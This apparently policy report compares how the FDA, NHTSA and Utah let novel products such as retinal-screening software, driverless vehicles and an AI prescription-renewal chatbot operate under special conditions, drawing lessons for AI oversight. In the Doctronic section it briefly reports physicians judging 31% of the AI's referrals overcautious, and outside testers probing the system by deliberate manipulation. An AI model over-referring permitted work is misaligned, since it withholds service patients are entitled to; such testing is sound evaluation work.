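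Missing data add to the uncertainty. The analysis left out 73 of the 892 people who completed the procedures, because the readers could not grade their images or the software did not produce a result. In the worst case in the FDA's summary, where all 35 people without a completed expert grade had the disease, sensitivity would have been 80.7%. The FDA still accepted the device, for reasons specific to the disease. Retinopathy progresses slowly, and patients with diabetes should have an eye examination every year anyway, so a later test could catch a missed case. The software had also found every patient whose retinopathy was beyond the lowest grade that counted as more than mild, though it missed a few with swelling in the centre of the retina.

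The predictive values depend on how common the disease is among the patients tested. About a quarter of the people in the analysis had it, partly because of how IDx recruited them. In a clinic where 10% of patients had the disease, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 48%, so roughly half of the referrals would be unnecessary. The FDA considered this a small harm because a referral leads only to an examination that the patient should have anyway.

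IDx also tested consistency. Three operators with two cameras examined 24 people ten times each, and the software gave the same answer every time for 23 of them. For the other person, one of the ten answers differed.

### The special controls and the companies that followed

The FDA turned what it had learned from this one application into six special controls for the whole class:

1. The manufacturer must document the software and its algorithms, the image quality that it needs, its cybersecurity, and what happens if a component fails.
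2. Clinical data must show sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals, under realistic conditions. The data must also show how results vary with the user and the camera.
3. The manufacturer must provide a training programme on taking good images.
4. It must test how well the training works.
5. It must have a protocol that describes how much technical change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.
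6. The labelling must explain how to use the device, summarise the trial, and warn that the result is only a screening diagnosis.

These controls do not include the minimum values of 85.0% and 82.5%. A competitor must measure sensitivity, but the regulation sets no minimum. The FDA decides whether the result is high enough when it judges whether the new device is substantially equivalent to a predicate. As with the FAA's special conditions on cybersecurity, the published rule sets out what a company must show, and the regulator decides in each case how much is enough.

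The class is also wider than the product, covering any prescription software with an "adaptive algorithm" that screens images of the eye for retinal disease, not just diabetic retinopathy. The word "adaptive" is a little misleading, because the FDA reviewed one numbered version of IDx-DR and required a new submission before any significant change.

Two competitors used the class. The FDA cleared Eyenuk's EyeArt software on August 3, 2020, and AEYE Health's AEYE-DS on November 10, 2022. Both companies avoided the De Novo procedure and knew the requirements in advance, but the second special control still required them to supply clinical data, which is expensive to collect. AEYE Health's evidence included a prospective study, according to Innolitics.

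It did not make reviews especially quick, either. The review of AEYE-DS took 199 days, against an average of 110 for eye devices, according to the 510k Database, an independent website that compiles FDA records. IDx, by then called Digital Diagnostics, had to file again for updates to its device. The FDA cleared one in June 2021 after 181 days and version 2.3 in June 2022 after 269 days, a total of 450 days, which is long for software. Each review took at least twice as long as the original approval, though the original review was expedited and the times for the updates may include days when the FDA was waiting for the company.

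### Where the public can comment

The FDA did not ask for public comment on IDx-DR's special controls before imposing them. In the De Novo process, an applicant sends the FDA a request, and the FDA replies with an order addressed to the applicant. The FDA's letter to IDx already contained a regulation number, 886.1100, for the new class.

The FDA then publishes the classification in the Federal Register, but this can take years. It published IDx-DR's class on January 21, 2022, in *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022), a final order that took effect the same day. This was nearly four years after the grant and almost a year and a half after the FDA had cleared Eyenuk's product under that class. The heart-imaging order of June 2026 followed the same pattern. It came more than three years after the FDA granted the application in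 February 2023, and the published text has no comment period, even after publication.

The aviation procedure is more open at this stage, since the FAA must invite comments before or after it issues a special condition. Yet a special condition binds only one design, while the FDA's controls bind every company that wants to enter the class. There is a decent argument for the FDA's approach, since the agency has only 120 days to decide and competitors can read the controls before applying. But the controls reflect the first applicant's product and evidence, and nobody else can suggest what is missing.

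Some of the omissions are clear in hindsight. Only 1.6% of the trial's participants, about 14 people, were Asian, and the six controls do not require a later company to test enough people from each important subgroup. The special controls that the FDA wrote in 2023 for heart-imaging software do require this, as well as test data that are independent of the training data. Perhaps an outside commenter would have asked for both in 2018.

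The FDA is more open than the FAA about evidence. Its summary for IDx-DR includes the trial's design and results, the patients excluded from the analysis, and a table matching each risk to a control. However, outsiders could see the results only after the FDA had decided. For the Boeing 787's battery, they could comment on the FAA's requirement but could not see the test plan.

### Approving changes in advance

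The fifth control for IDx-DR required the manufacturer to define which changes would need a new submission to the FDA. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer instead lists changes that would normally need a new submission, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission.

The FDA raised the idea of pre-approving changes in a 2019 discussion paper with 18 questions for the public. In December 2022, Congress added section 515C to the main statute on medical devices. It lets the FDA approve plans for future changes to devices that need premarket approval or a 510(k), provided that the device keeps its intended use. A device cleared through the 510(k) route must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. The FDA may require labelling, set performance requirements, and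 require notification if the device does not work as intended. For De Novo devices, the FDA relies on the separate section that governs that route.

The FDA published draft guidance in April 2023 and the final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, a post on a law firm's blog about the FDA, found that the recommendations had barely changed from the draft, although the FDA had widened the title from machine learning to all AI. In August 2025, the FDA replaced the 2024 guidance with the current version, which has the same title (2025) and recommends the same three parts. The guidance is not legally binding, and anyone can comment on it at any time. As with De Novo requests, however, the public cannot comment on an individual company's plan.

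A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change, the reason for it and the resulting specifications. It also states how often updates will occur, whether software will make them automatically, and whether they will be the same on every device.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It must include acceptance criteria that the manufacturer fixes beforehand.
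- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

The heart-imaging order shows how a special control can make such a plan compulsory. Caption Health applied in September 2022 for software that estimates how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. The FDA granted the request on February 24, 2023, eight weeks after section 515C became law, and included the plan in its definition of the new class. The order's requirements are binding, unlike the guidance. To enter the class, a company must document its planned changes and how it will test them, assess the risks of those changes, and give users a version history.

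If a manufacturer departs from its plan, the law generally treats the device as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can seek a seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan also generally requires a new submission. If the FDA and the company cannot agree on a plan, the FDA may still authorise the device without one.

### An example with numbers

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model to reduce false alarms. The plan allows this if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity stays within a set margin of the original device's. The FDA uses letters in place of figures, so the following numbers are only an illustration.

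Suppose the original device detects 90% of unstable episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. The manufacturer must show that the new version detects at least 87%. In a test on 2,000 episodes, the new version detects 1,790, or 89.5%. The 95% confidence interval extends down to about 88%, so the update passes this part of the test. If the new version had instead detected 179 of 200 episodes, the detection rate would be the same, but the interval would extend down to about 85% and the update would fail.

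Each update is always compared with the original version, not the most recent one. Otherwise, five updates that each lost 3 points could lower sensitivity from 90% to 75% while passing every test. Similarly, the statute requires a competitor that uses a device with a plan as its predicate to compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed before the manufacturer made any changes under the plan.

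The manufacturer runs these tests itself and must keep the evidence it would otherwise have submitted. The FDA does not review each update before release and does not intend to re-examine such updates when the company next applies. How well the system works therefore depends heavily on the protocol. A gap in the protocol like the one in the test plan for the 787's batteries would affect every update made under it until someone noticed.

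### What a plan presupposes

The FDA's other examples show where it draws the line:

| Hypothetical software | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Detects unstable patients | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Claiming to predict instability before it starts |
| Analyses skin lesions for primary care providers | Using more smartphones with suitable cameras | Using a heat-sensing camera, or giving results directly to patients |
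| Recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a certain condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the planned one |
| Flags misplaced feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity, and more X-ray machines | Also detecting a collapsed lung |

The limit on intended use is the strictest. The FDA believes that, for most new uses, it would be hard to judge in advance whether a device would remain safe, so a plan should generally also keep the device within its approved indications (the conditions and patients it is for). In the example, the collapsed-lung function would need a new submission even though it is as accurate as the original feeding-tube function.

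The patient-monitoring example is probably the most relevant to frontier AI. The manufacturer retrains the model to improve sensitivity and unexpectedly finds that it can also predict patient instability. The FDA requires the company to file a new submission before it claims the new function, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. This works for a monitor because the company can leave the new ability out of its instructions and claims. It would work less well for a general-purpose model, whose users can find and use a new ability whether or not the developer advertises it.

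A plan also works only if the manufacturer can measure the device's performance against a numerical target. The FDA recommends linking every change to a specific test, using data that are independent of the training data and generally come from different sites. Measuring performance this way was possible for IDx-DR because expert readers could establish the right answer for each patient. For many uses of a general-purpose model, such as giving advice, experts may disagree about the right answer, and there may be no agreed way to score a partly correct one.

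Finally, the changes have to be few and predictable. The FDA recommends "a limited number of modifications" that are specific and can be verified by the manufacturer. It is willing to consider software that updates itself automatically, but suggests that manufacturers define the range within which it may change. An earlier use of these plans, which the FDA (2024) described in draft guidance for all types of devices, involves very narrow changes. Laboratories test whether an antibiotic works against a bacterium by comparing a measurement with a cut-off value. The FDA posts changes to these values on its website, and test makers can use a plan to adopt them. Retraining a frontier model is far less predictable, because it may alter the model's behaviour on thousands of tasks at once.

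### Generative AI devices

The FDA has so far published only partial information on how many medical devices use generative AI, meaning models that produce text or other content. Doctors and patients cannot yet rely on its public list of authorised AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, to tell which ones use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The agency says it plans to identify these devices in a future update, and it encourages manufacturers to include the information in their public summaries.

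The plan guidance applies to all AI-enabled devices the FDA reviews, which would include generative ones. But the FDA wrote in December 2024 that it had tailored many of the recommendations to machine learning, because most of the plans it had reviewed were for machine-learning devices. The guidance's six examples involve detection, measurement or recommended settings, and none is a chatbot.

A manufacturer could fit a language model into this system by restricting what it does. IDx-DR can give only three answers: disease detected, disease not detected, or images not good enough. If a language model had to choose from a similar list, the manufacturer could calculate its sensitivity and specificity in the same way. If the model can write anything, the manufacturer must first decide which statements count as errors and how serious each one is. A short list of special controls cannot easily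 settle these questions for every product in a class.

Updates could be harder still. Under a change control plan, the manufacturer describes the data and methods it will use to retrain its model. A company that builds a medical product on another developer's language model may not know what data or methods that developer uses, and the developer may replace the model on its own schedule. The company could keep using the old version for as long as the developer offers it, or test each new version against the criteria in its plan. Testing would help only if the FDA accepted that tests of the finished product could make up for not knowing how the developer had changed the model.

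## Driverless vehicles: exemptions from US safety standards

Aviation regulators write special conditions to fill gaps in their standards, but US road vehicle rules require equipment that driverless vehicles may not need. They require mirrors, windshield wipers and brake pedals because their drafters assumed that a person would be driving. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which writes these rules, can exempt a company from some of them and attach conditions. It has used its main exemption power for automated vehicles only twice, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces a Host of Actions on Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Nuro received the first exemption in 2020 for a delivery vehicle, and Zoox received the second in July 2026 for a robotaxi.

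Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. NHTSA does not issue type certificates, but it can investigate defects and require recalls afterwards. None of the standards covers how well an automated system drives, so a company can run driverless cars without federal approval if the cars keep the equipment the standards require. Tolomia (2026), in *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*, reports that Waymo needs no exemption because its cars keep conventional controls.

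### Four grounds, a cap and an end date

NHTSA's procedure is in part 555 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Temporary Exemption from Motor Vehicle Safety and Bumper Standards*. A manufacturer must explain why the exemption would be in the public interest, and must rely on at least one of four grounds:

| Ground | What the manufacturer must show | Longest period | Limit on numbers |
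|---|---|---|---|
| Economic hardship | It tried in good faith to comply, and complying would cause substantial hardship | 3 years | Open only to companies that made 10,000 vehicles or fewer in the previous year |
| New safety feature | The feature is at least as safe as the standard | 2 years | 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months |
| Low-emission vehicle | The exemption would not unreasonably lower safety | 2 years | 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months |
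| Equivalent overall safety | The whole vehicle is at least as safe as a non-exempt one | 2 years | 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months |

NHTSA publishes a notice of the application and takes comments. It holds no hearing, but anyone may ask for an informal meeting. The agency keeps a public file with the application, the supporting data and memoranda of these meetings, but leaves out confidential business information. It then publishes its decision with reasons. Outsiders can therefore see much more of this process than of an FAA issue paper. Each exempted vehicle carries a label that lists the standards it does not meet, and anyone may petition NHTSA to change or end an exemption.

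The cap and the end date provide limited protection. They restrict only production, so a vehicle built in the last week of an exemption can stay on the road for years. A company that files a proper renewal application at least 60 days before the exemption ends also keeps it until NHTSA decides, and Part 555 sets no deadline for that decision.

### Nuro's delivery vehicle

Nuro's R2, which the official documents call the R2X, is an electric delivery vehicle with a top speed of 25 mph and no seats. It belongs to a class of low-speed vehicles that NHTSA created in 1998, when people had begun to drive vehicles the size of golf carts on public roads. At the time, vehicles in this class had to meet just one safety standard. In October 2018 Nuro asked for an exemption from three of its requirements, relying on the low-emission ground. NHTSA's *Nuro, Inc.; Grant of Temporary Exemption for a Low-Speed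 Vehicle* (2020) sets out the reasoning on each:

- Mirrors let a driver see what is behind the vehicle. The R2 uses cameras and other sensors instead, and protruding mirrors could injure pedestrians.
- A windshield made of approved glass gives the driver a clear view and helps keep people inside the vehicle in a crash. The R2 has no driver or passengers.
- The backup camera's image must disappear soon after the vehicle stops reversing, so that it does not distract the driver. Software does not get distracted, and it can use the rear view while driving forward.

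NHTSA published the petition in March 2019 with 39 questions, and gave the public 60 days to comment instead of the usual 30. It received 24 comments, including some from car industry associations, safety groups, the grocery chain Kroger, and the mayor and police chief of Scottsdale, Arizona.

Hardly anyone defended the mirror and windshield requirements, and the main dispute was about the software. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, argued that mirror rules rely on a human looking into the mirrors and reacting, so Nuro should have to show that its software would respond as well as a person. Other safety groups and the association of state vehicle administrators also wanted evidence of how well the R2 drove. Securing America's Future Energy, another advocacy group, replied that the law only requires a comparison of the exempted vehicle with a compliant one, and that a compliant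 R2 would have the same software.

NHTSA agreed with the second argument. It could cite the R1, a very similar vehicle with mirrors and a windshield, which Nuro had put on the road in Scottsdale in December 2018 without an exemption. NHTSA added that it had no reason to think the software posed an unreasonable risk.

This is a fair reading of the statute, but the choice of baseline decided the case. If NHTSA had compared the R2 with a human-driven low-speed vehicle, Nuro would have had to prove much more. The agency left open whether driving ability might count for a vehicle that needed many more exemptions.

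Two commenters objected that mirrors and windshields had nothing to do with low emissions. NHTSA answered that the law requires no such link, but it also granted the petition on the ground of equivalent overall safety. The second ground addressed a reasonable concern, since the low-emission ground permits some loss of safety.

NHTSA was careful about unsupported claims. Nuro said that without a rigid windshield frame, the R2's front could crumple to protect pedestrians. Commenters pointed out that Nuro had supplied no proof, and NHTSA left the feature out of its safety finding.

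NHTSA accepted less evidence when Advocates for Highway Safety asked whether the R2 would brake for an object behind it. The agency replied that the camera standard covers only what the driver can see, and that writing a braking requirement would take too much research for an exemption covering a limited number of vehicles.

Nuro and NHTSA also had to agree on how to test the backup camera. NHTSA's procedure requires a full fuel tank, a driver's seat, a steering wheel and a driver's door, and the R2 has none of these. Nuro proposed using a fully charged battery, the remote operator's seat, wheels pointing forward and the cargo doors instead, and NHTSA accepted. The adapted procedure was in effect a means of compliance, and the public could comment on it before the decision. Only the vehicle administrators commented on it, and they were sceptical about the remote operator's seat.

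### Conditions without a standard behind them

The law lets NHTSA grant an exemption on terms that it considers appropriate. The agency used this power to oversee the same software that it had left out of its safety comparison. Nuro and the Alliance of Automobile Manufacturers wanted any reporting to stay close to the waived requirements, but NHTSA thought this would weaken its oversight and teach it too little. The main terms were:

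- Nuro must report any crash within 24 hours. Within another seven days it must send data on the crash, and if the software was driving, a timeline of the previous 30 seconds that shows what the software detected.
- Every 90 days it must report miles driven, software changes, traffic violations, encounters with police and every occasion when a remote operator took over.
- After a cybersecurity incident that could affect safety, it must stop the whole fleet, tell NHTSA within 24 hours and get the agency's approval before restarting.
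- It must keep ownership of the vehicles, be able to order all of them to stop, and run a hotline or similar channel for safety concerns.

The reporting duties last for the life of each vehicle, as two commenters had asked. The Alliance had wanted them to end with the two-year exemption.

NHTSA's outreach requirement is weaker than its explanation suggested. The vehicle administrators and AAA, the motorists' organisation, had stressed the importance of working with local communities. NHTSA wrote in its explanation that the terms would require Nuro to certify that it had engaged with state and local authorities. The term itself only requires Nuro to coordinate with them "as required by the laws or regulations of that jurisdiction", which adds little to what Nuro already had to do.

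NHTSA could make Nuro halt its fleet after a hack, but it also saw a limit to its power. When the Center for Auto Safety asked for a release inside the cargo compartments, like the trunk release in cars, the agency replied that the trunk standard does not cover low-speed vehicles and that it had no legal basis to extend it to the R2, even as a condition of the exemption.

### Petitions without an answer

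NHTSA opened General Motors' petition for comment on the same day as Nuro's, but had not said whether it would approve GM's petition when it granted Nuro's, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuro Self-Driving Car Scores First Federal Regulator Approval*. GM's petition evidently never succeeded, since Zoox's exemption was only the second. GM's self-driving subsidiary, Cruise, sought an exemption for a shuttle called the Origin. Levin's *In A First, U.S. Clears Zoox's Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis For Paid Rides* reports that Cruise never received one and no longer exists.

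NHTSA must publish its reasons when it grants or denies a petition, but it doesn't have to give any while a petition is pending. Other companies could at least have learned from a refusal what was missing.

### Zoox's two exemptions

Zoox, which Amazon owns, makes a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals and seats for four passengers facing each other. Zoox first certified that the vehicle met the standards, and in 2022 NHTSA began to investigate that claim, according to Just Auto. In April 2025 the agency extended a separate exemption programme, for demonstrations, to vehicles built in the United States. Zoox applied in June with its *Request for Exemption under 49 U.S.C. § 30114* (2025) and received the exemption in August, which closed the investigation. The exemption required Zoox to remove or cover its claims of compliance, and allowed it to carry passengers but not to charge them.

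Zoox needed a Part 555 exemption to charge for rides. The exemption NHTSA granted covers parts of eight standards, which Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026) lists: defrosting, wipers, lamps, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glazing and crash protection. Some of the waivers are small, such as the one on crash protection, which concerns where airbag warning labels go, according to Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* (2026). But the Zoox vehicle carries people, so NHTSA could not argue that there was nobody inside to protect. It found that the vehicle was as safe overall as a compliant one.

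The exemption runs from July 31, 2026 to July 31, 2028. Zoox could begin charging passengers in Las Vegas from August 10, but in California it would also need permits from two state agencies, Levin reports. NHTSA's ordinary powers over defects still apply, and Zoox had recently recalled its software to improve how the vehicles respond to smoke, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Amazon's Zoox wins limited federal approval for its autonomous vehicle*.

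The biggest change since Nuro's exemption is in how NHTSA handles software updates. Nuro had to report them. Zoox operates under an "operational authorization", a separate document that sets the conditions for running its vehicles and that NHTSA can revise without rewriting the exemption. Under NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions*, a manufacturer can ask to change its operating locations, its terms or the vehicle's capabilities. This approach needs less foresight than the FDA's change control plans but more staff time, because NHTSA has to consider each request. NHTSA plans to publish every authorisation but describes no comment period for revisions, so the public may have a formal say on the original exemption but not on later expansions of the vehicle's permitted uses.

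### Did the process get faster?

In June 2025 the Department of Transportation announced a faster Part 555 process and promised that companies would no longer wait "years" for approval. CBT News' *DOT fast tracks AV exemption review process* reported that NHTSA expected reviews to take months. The two decided cases allow a rough comparison. The date of Zoox's application comes from PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Cars Get Special Pass from Safety Rules* (2026).

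| Step | Nuro | Zoox |
|---|---|---|
| Application | October 23, 2018 | August 22, 2025 |
| Request for comments | March 19, 2019 | March 11, 2026 |
| Time allowed for comments | 60 days | 30 days |
| Decision | February 11, 2020 | July 30, 2026 |
| Total time | 476 days | 342 days |

Zoox waited about four and a half months less than Nuro, although its vehicle needed relief from more standards. Zoox saved all of that time after NHTSA asked for comments, including a month from the shorter comment period. The stage before that took longer for Zoox (201 days against 147), even though NHTSA had changed its rules in 2018 to publish petitions sooner. Two cases cannot show a trend, and Zoox had already been through the demonstration programme. A wait of "years" describes the unanswered petitions better than Nuro's, so the test will be whether NHTSA decides every petition. One from Robomart, for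 a low-speed delivery vehicle, was under review in July 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Levin notes that Tesla would need similar approval for its Cybercab.

On July 31, 2026, NHTSA also published an interim final rule, which an agency can put into effect before it considers comments. The public had until August 31 to comment. The rule lets NHTSA extend an exemption to vehicles built before it was granted, so companies do not have to scrap or park a finished fleet. But companies can also build vehicles in the expectation of an exemption, which may make it harder for NHTSA to refuse one.

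### Evidence for a general rule

NHTSA justified Nuro's exemption partly by the information it would produce for later rules. Even if a company used its full two-year allowance of 5,000 vehicles, the evidence on deaths would probably still be weak when the exemption ended, though minor crashes are more common and would be informative much sooner. Suppose each vehicle drove 40,000 miles a year, or 200 million miles for the fleet, and that human drivers are involved in roughly one death per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its vehicles had a lower death rate, the company would need about 300 million miles without a death. That would take the full fleet a year and a half, and no company could have all its vehicles on the road from the first day. If the same fleet were five times as dangerous as human drivers, it would be involved in about ten deaths a year, so the power to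 stop the vehicles matters more than the cap on their number.

General rules have begun to follow, though not because of such evidence. In 2026 NHTSA proposed to adapt its standards on wipers and defrosters to vehicles without steering wheels or pedals, according to PolicyRisk. In June it proposed to allow robotaxis without brake pedals, and that proposal was still pending on July 30 (Funk, 2026, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*). Both proposals came before Zoox could carry paying passengers under its exemption. They rely on much the same reasoning as the Nuro decision, that equipment for a human driver is useless without one. That reasoning is probably enough to justify removing a requirement.

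NHTSA does not yet have a standard for how well the software drives. Hunton describes a three-year, $5 million consortium that NHTSA is funding to gather data for the first one, more than six years after the agency began to collect reports from Nuro. The exemption terms required Nuro to send those reports to NHTSA, but did not require either of them to publish the results. The reports also come from an odd sample of vehicles. A company accepts the reporting terms because its vehicle lacks a mirror or a pedal, which has little to do with how well it drives, and the terms don't cover Waymo's cars.

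Reason's *The Trump Administration Just Named a Front-Runner in the Robotaxi Race* (2026) argues that Zoox, as the only company with a commercial robotaxi exemption, could shape the general standards to suit its own technology, especially since NHTSA has said that its oversight will evolve with that technology. Other companies can apply for exemptions and comment on proposed standards, so the advantage is not permanent. But the FDA's controls for retinal software closely followed the first applicant's product, and NHTSA will know Zoox's vehicle better than those of companies still waiting for a decision.

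## Utah's agreements with individual AI companies

Utah can let a single company use an AI product in a way that state rules would otherwise prohibit. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024, amended 2026) set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which signs "regulatory mitigation agreements" with companies and studies the results. In December 2024, the office announced its first agreement, with the maker of a chatbot for school students. Its most disputed agreement lets an AI system renew prescriptions.

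### What the law allows

Anyone who uses AI in Utah, or wants to, may apply. An applicant must show that it has the technical skill and money to run the test and a plan to monitor the risks. The likely benefits to consumers must be large enough that they may outweigh those risks, and the test must be suitably limited. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the head of the agency that regulates the field must also sign the agreement.

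An agreement can permit a use that a rule would otherwise prevent. It can also reduce civil fines, or give the company time to correct a violation before the state penalises it. Since 2026 the office has also been able to sign a "joint interpretation agreement", which clarifies how an existing rule applies to a product. Utah cannot waive federal law, and any state law that the agreement does not mention still applies.

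Each agreement must specify the limits on use, the safeguards, the relief, the disclosures to consumers and the reports that the office will audit. The office may end an agreement at any time and for any reason. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office may extend it twice, so a test can last at most three years. Once an agreement ends, the relief stops even for a product already in use, which is stricter than the federal vehicle exemptions.

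By November 30 each year, the office must report to a legislative committee on its findings, its research plans and any laws it recommends. In 2026, the Utah Legislature amended the law to require the office to also report the agreements it has signed.

### A chatbot for school students

Utah restricts therapy to licensed professionals, so a chatbot that talks to teenagers about their emotions risks breaking the licensing rules. ElizaChat, a Utah company that sells such a chatbot to schools, was the first to sign an agreement with the state. Utah agreed to give the company 30 days to correct a violation before facing penalties (TechBuzz News, 2024). ElizaChat must connect users with licensed therapists when they need one, and consumer protection law still applies to it.

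This modest relief protects the company if a conversation strays into therapy by accident, but it does not authorise the chatbot to provide therapy. The office's *ElizaChat* page describes a phased rollout in participating school districts, with parental consent, limits on topics and immediate referral to a trusted adult when a student seems to be at high risk. The company must report regularly on performance, safety and outcomes, but the page includes no results.

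Before signing, the state held public feedback sessions in October 2024 and, according to the office's *2024 Year-end Accountability Report* (2024), also surveyed licensed professionals and held a listening tour, panels and focus groups.

The legislature passed a law on mental-health chatbots in its 2025 session, and Utah Business (2026) reported that it codified many provisions of the ElizaChat agreement. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Overview of Utah’s 2025 Enacted AI Legislation* (2025), the law covers generative AI that a reasonable person would believe can provide therapy, but excludes tools that give only scripted answers. Utah had a general rule within months of the first agreement, far faster than the FAA has moved on aircraft cybersecurity. But a school pilot announced in December could not have produced much evidence by the spring, so the consultations probably contributed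 more to the law than the pilot did.

Companies also have a reason to take part early. When the programme opened, one company's representative told TechBuzz News (2024) that the more the company shared with the state, "the better opportunity we have to shape policy".

### Automated prescription renewals

Doctronic runs a health chatbot and a telehealth service that connects patients with doctors. It signed its agreement with the office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing on October 23 and 24, 2025. The office published the signed text under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The document includes Doctronic's proposal and a list of permitted drugs.

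The system can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new treatment, change a dose or handle controlled substances. A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient verifies their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The system checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription. If the dose or schedule has changed, a physician takes over.
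3. The system asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests, and whether the drug is working.
4. If the renewal meets clinical guidelines, the system sends it to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI. Otherwise a physician decides.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one. Before the system discusses a prescription, it must tell the patient that they are talking to an AI, how Doctronic will use their data and how to complain to the state. Doctronic may not sell the data or use it for advertising, even after removing names.

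Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reported 190 permitted drugs and a price of $4 per renewal. It also reported that the pilot excluded pain drugs. That is too broad, because the signed list includes ibuprofen, naproxen and a headache medicine containing the barbiturate butalbital. The list also includes blood thinners and antidepressants. The office later removed butalbital and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug.

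The proposal reduces physician review in three phases:

| Phase | Renewals covered | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10% of renewals each month |

The first phase is too small to rule out rare errors. If physicians found no dangerous renewal among 250, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 1 in 80, at 95% confidence. The office has since changed the threshold to 250 prescriptions in each group of medicines. This is an improvement because the system might handle blood-pressure drugs well and antidepressants badly. Doctronic also needs the office's approval to move to phase 2.

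The proposal lists what Doctronic will measure, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no minimum. As with the FDA's controls for retinal software, the regulator decides what results are good enough.

### Who is responsible for a mistake

The agreement does not limit a patient's right to sue. Doctronic must protect the state agencies from claims arising from the pilot. The licensing division agrees not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the agreement.

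The division also agrees not to discipline a physician for being the named prescriber on a renewal that the AI handled, if the physician had no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This conflicts with the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, which describe the licensing standards for responsible professionals as "untouched". A patient could still sue, but the threat of losing a licence, a strong reason for a physician to be careful, is much weaker.

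According to the same page, agreements also require malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or self-insurance. The agreement Doctronic signed contains no such clause, although Becker's Hospital Review reported that the company had obtained insurance. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, who finds the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. Her criticism seems fair, because the agreement leaves existing remedies in place without explaining how a court should apply them to decisions made by software.

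### What the first months showed

After about three months, the office said on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents from the company or the public. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system. The office thought harm to typical users was unlikely and noted that hard limits prevented the release of controlled drugs. It did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

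The state later released five months of data, which TechTarget reported. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

So for every 100 requests, the system recommended 72 renewals, and physicians would have wanted more information on six or seven of them. Without the phase 1 review, those six or seven would have gone straight to the pharmacy. The patients would not necessarily have been harmed, and Doctronic had rated the risk of each disagreement the office had seen by the three-month mark as minor to moderate at most. But the rate of agreement was well below the 99.2% agreement on treatment plans that Doctronic cited in its proposal. That number came from a study of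 urgent-care visits, a different task, and the company's founders were among its authors.

The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so the 91% figure does not measure how often the system failed to ask something important. Drug Topics (2026) published a related criticism from pharmacy practice, that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient renewing lisinopril but the system cannot.

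### The doctors' objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating physicians, wrote to the office on April 20, 2026, to recommend immediate suspension. It had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. The board argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every refill, and that otherwise a patient might stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

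The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a physician was still approving every renewal. This was a good reason not to suspend phase 1, but it did not answer the board's objection to the later phases. The officials also criticized the board for making its recommendation outside a public meeting, although they had signed the agreement without public comment.

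The board compared the AI with a physician who reassesses the patient at each refill. Doctronic argued in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If most renewals happen that way, an AI that asks eight sets of questions could be an improvement even if it falls short of the board's standard. The office took a similar approach in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) of May 6, where it examined whether to require access to patients' health records and considered what information prescribers across the country usually have. The agreement does not specify which comparison to use, so the parties argued about it after launch.

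The public had no chance to comment before the system was in use. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) came out on January 6, more than ten weeks after the signing, and Becker's Hospital Review reported that the programme had begun in December. The state has since published the agreement and summaries of Doctronic's reports, and it invites feedback online. Outsiders see less of an FAA issue paper, but the FAA has to ask for comments on the special condition itself.

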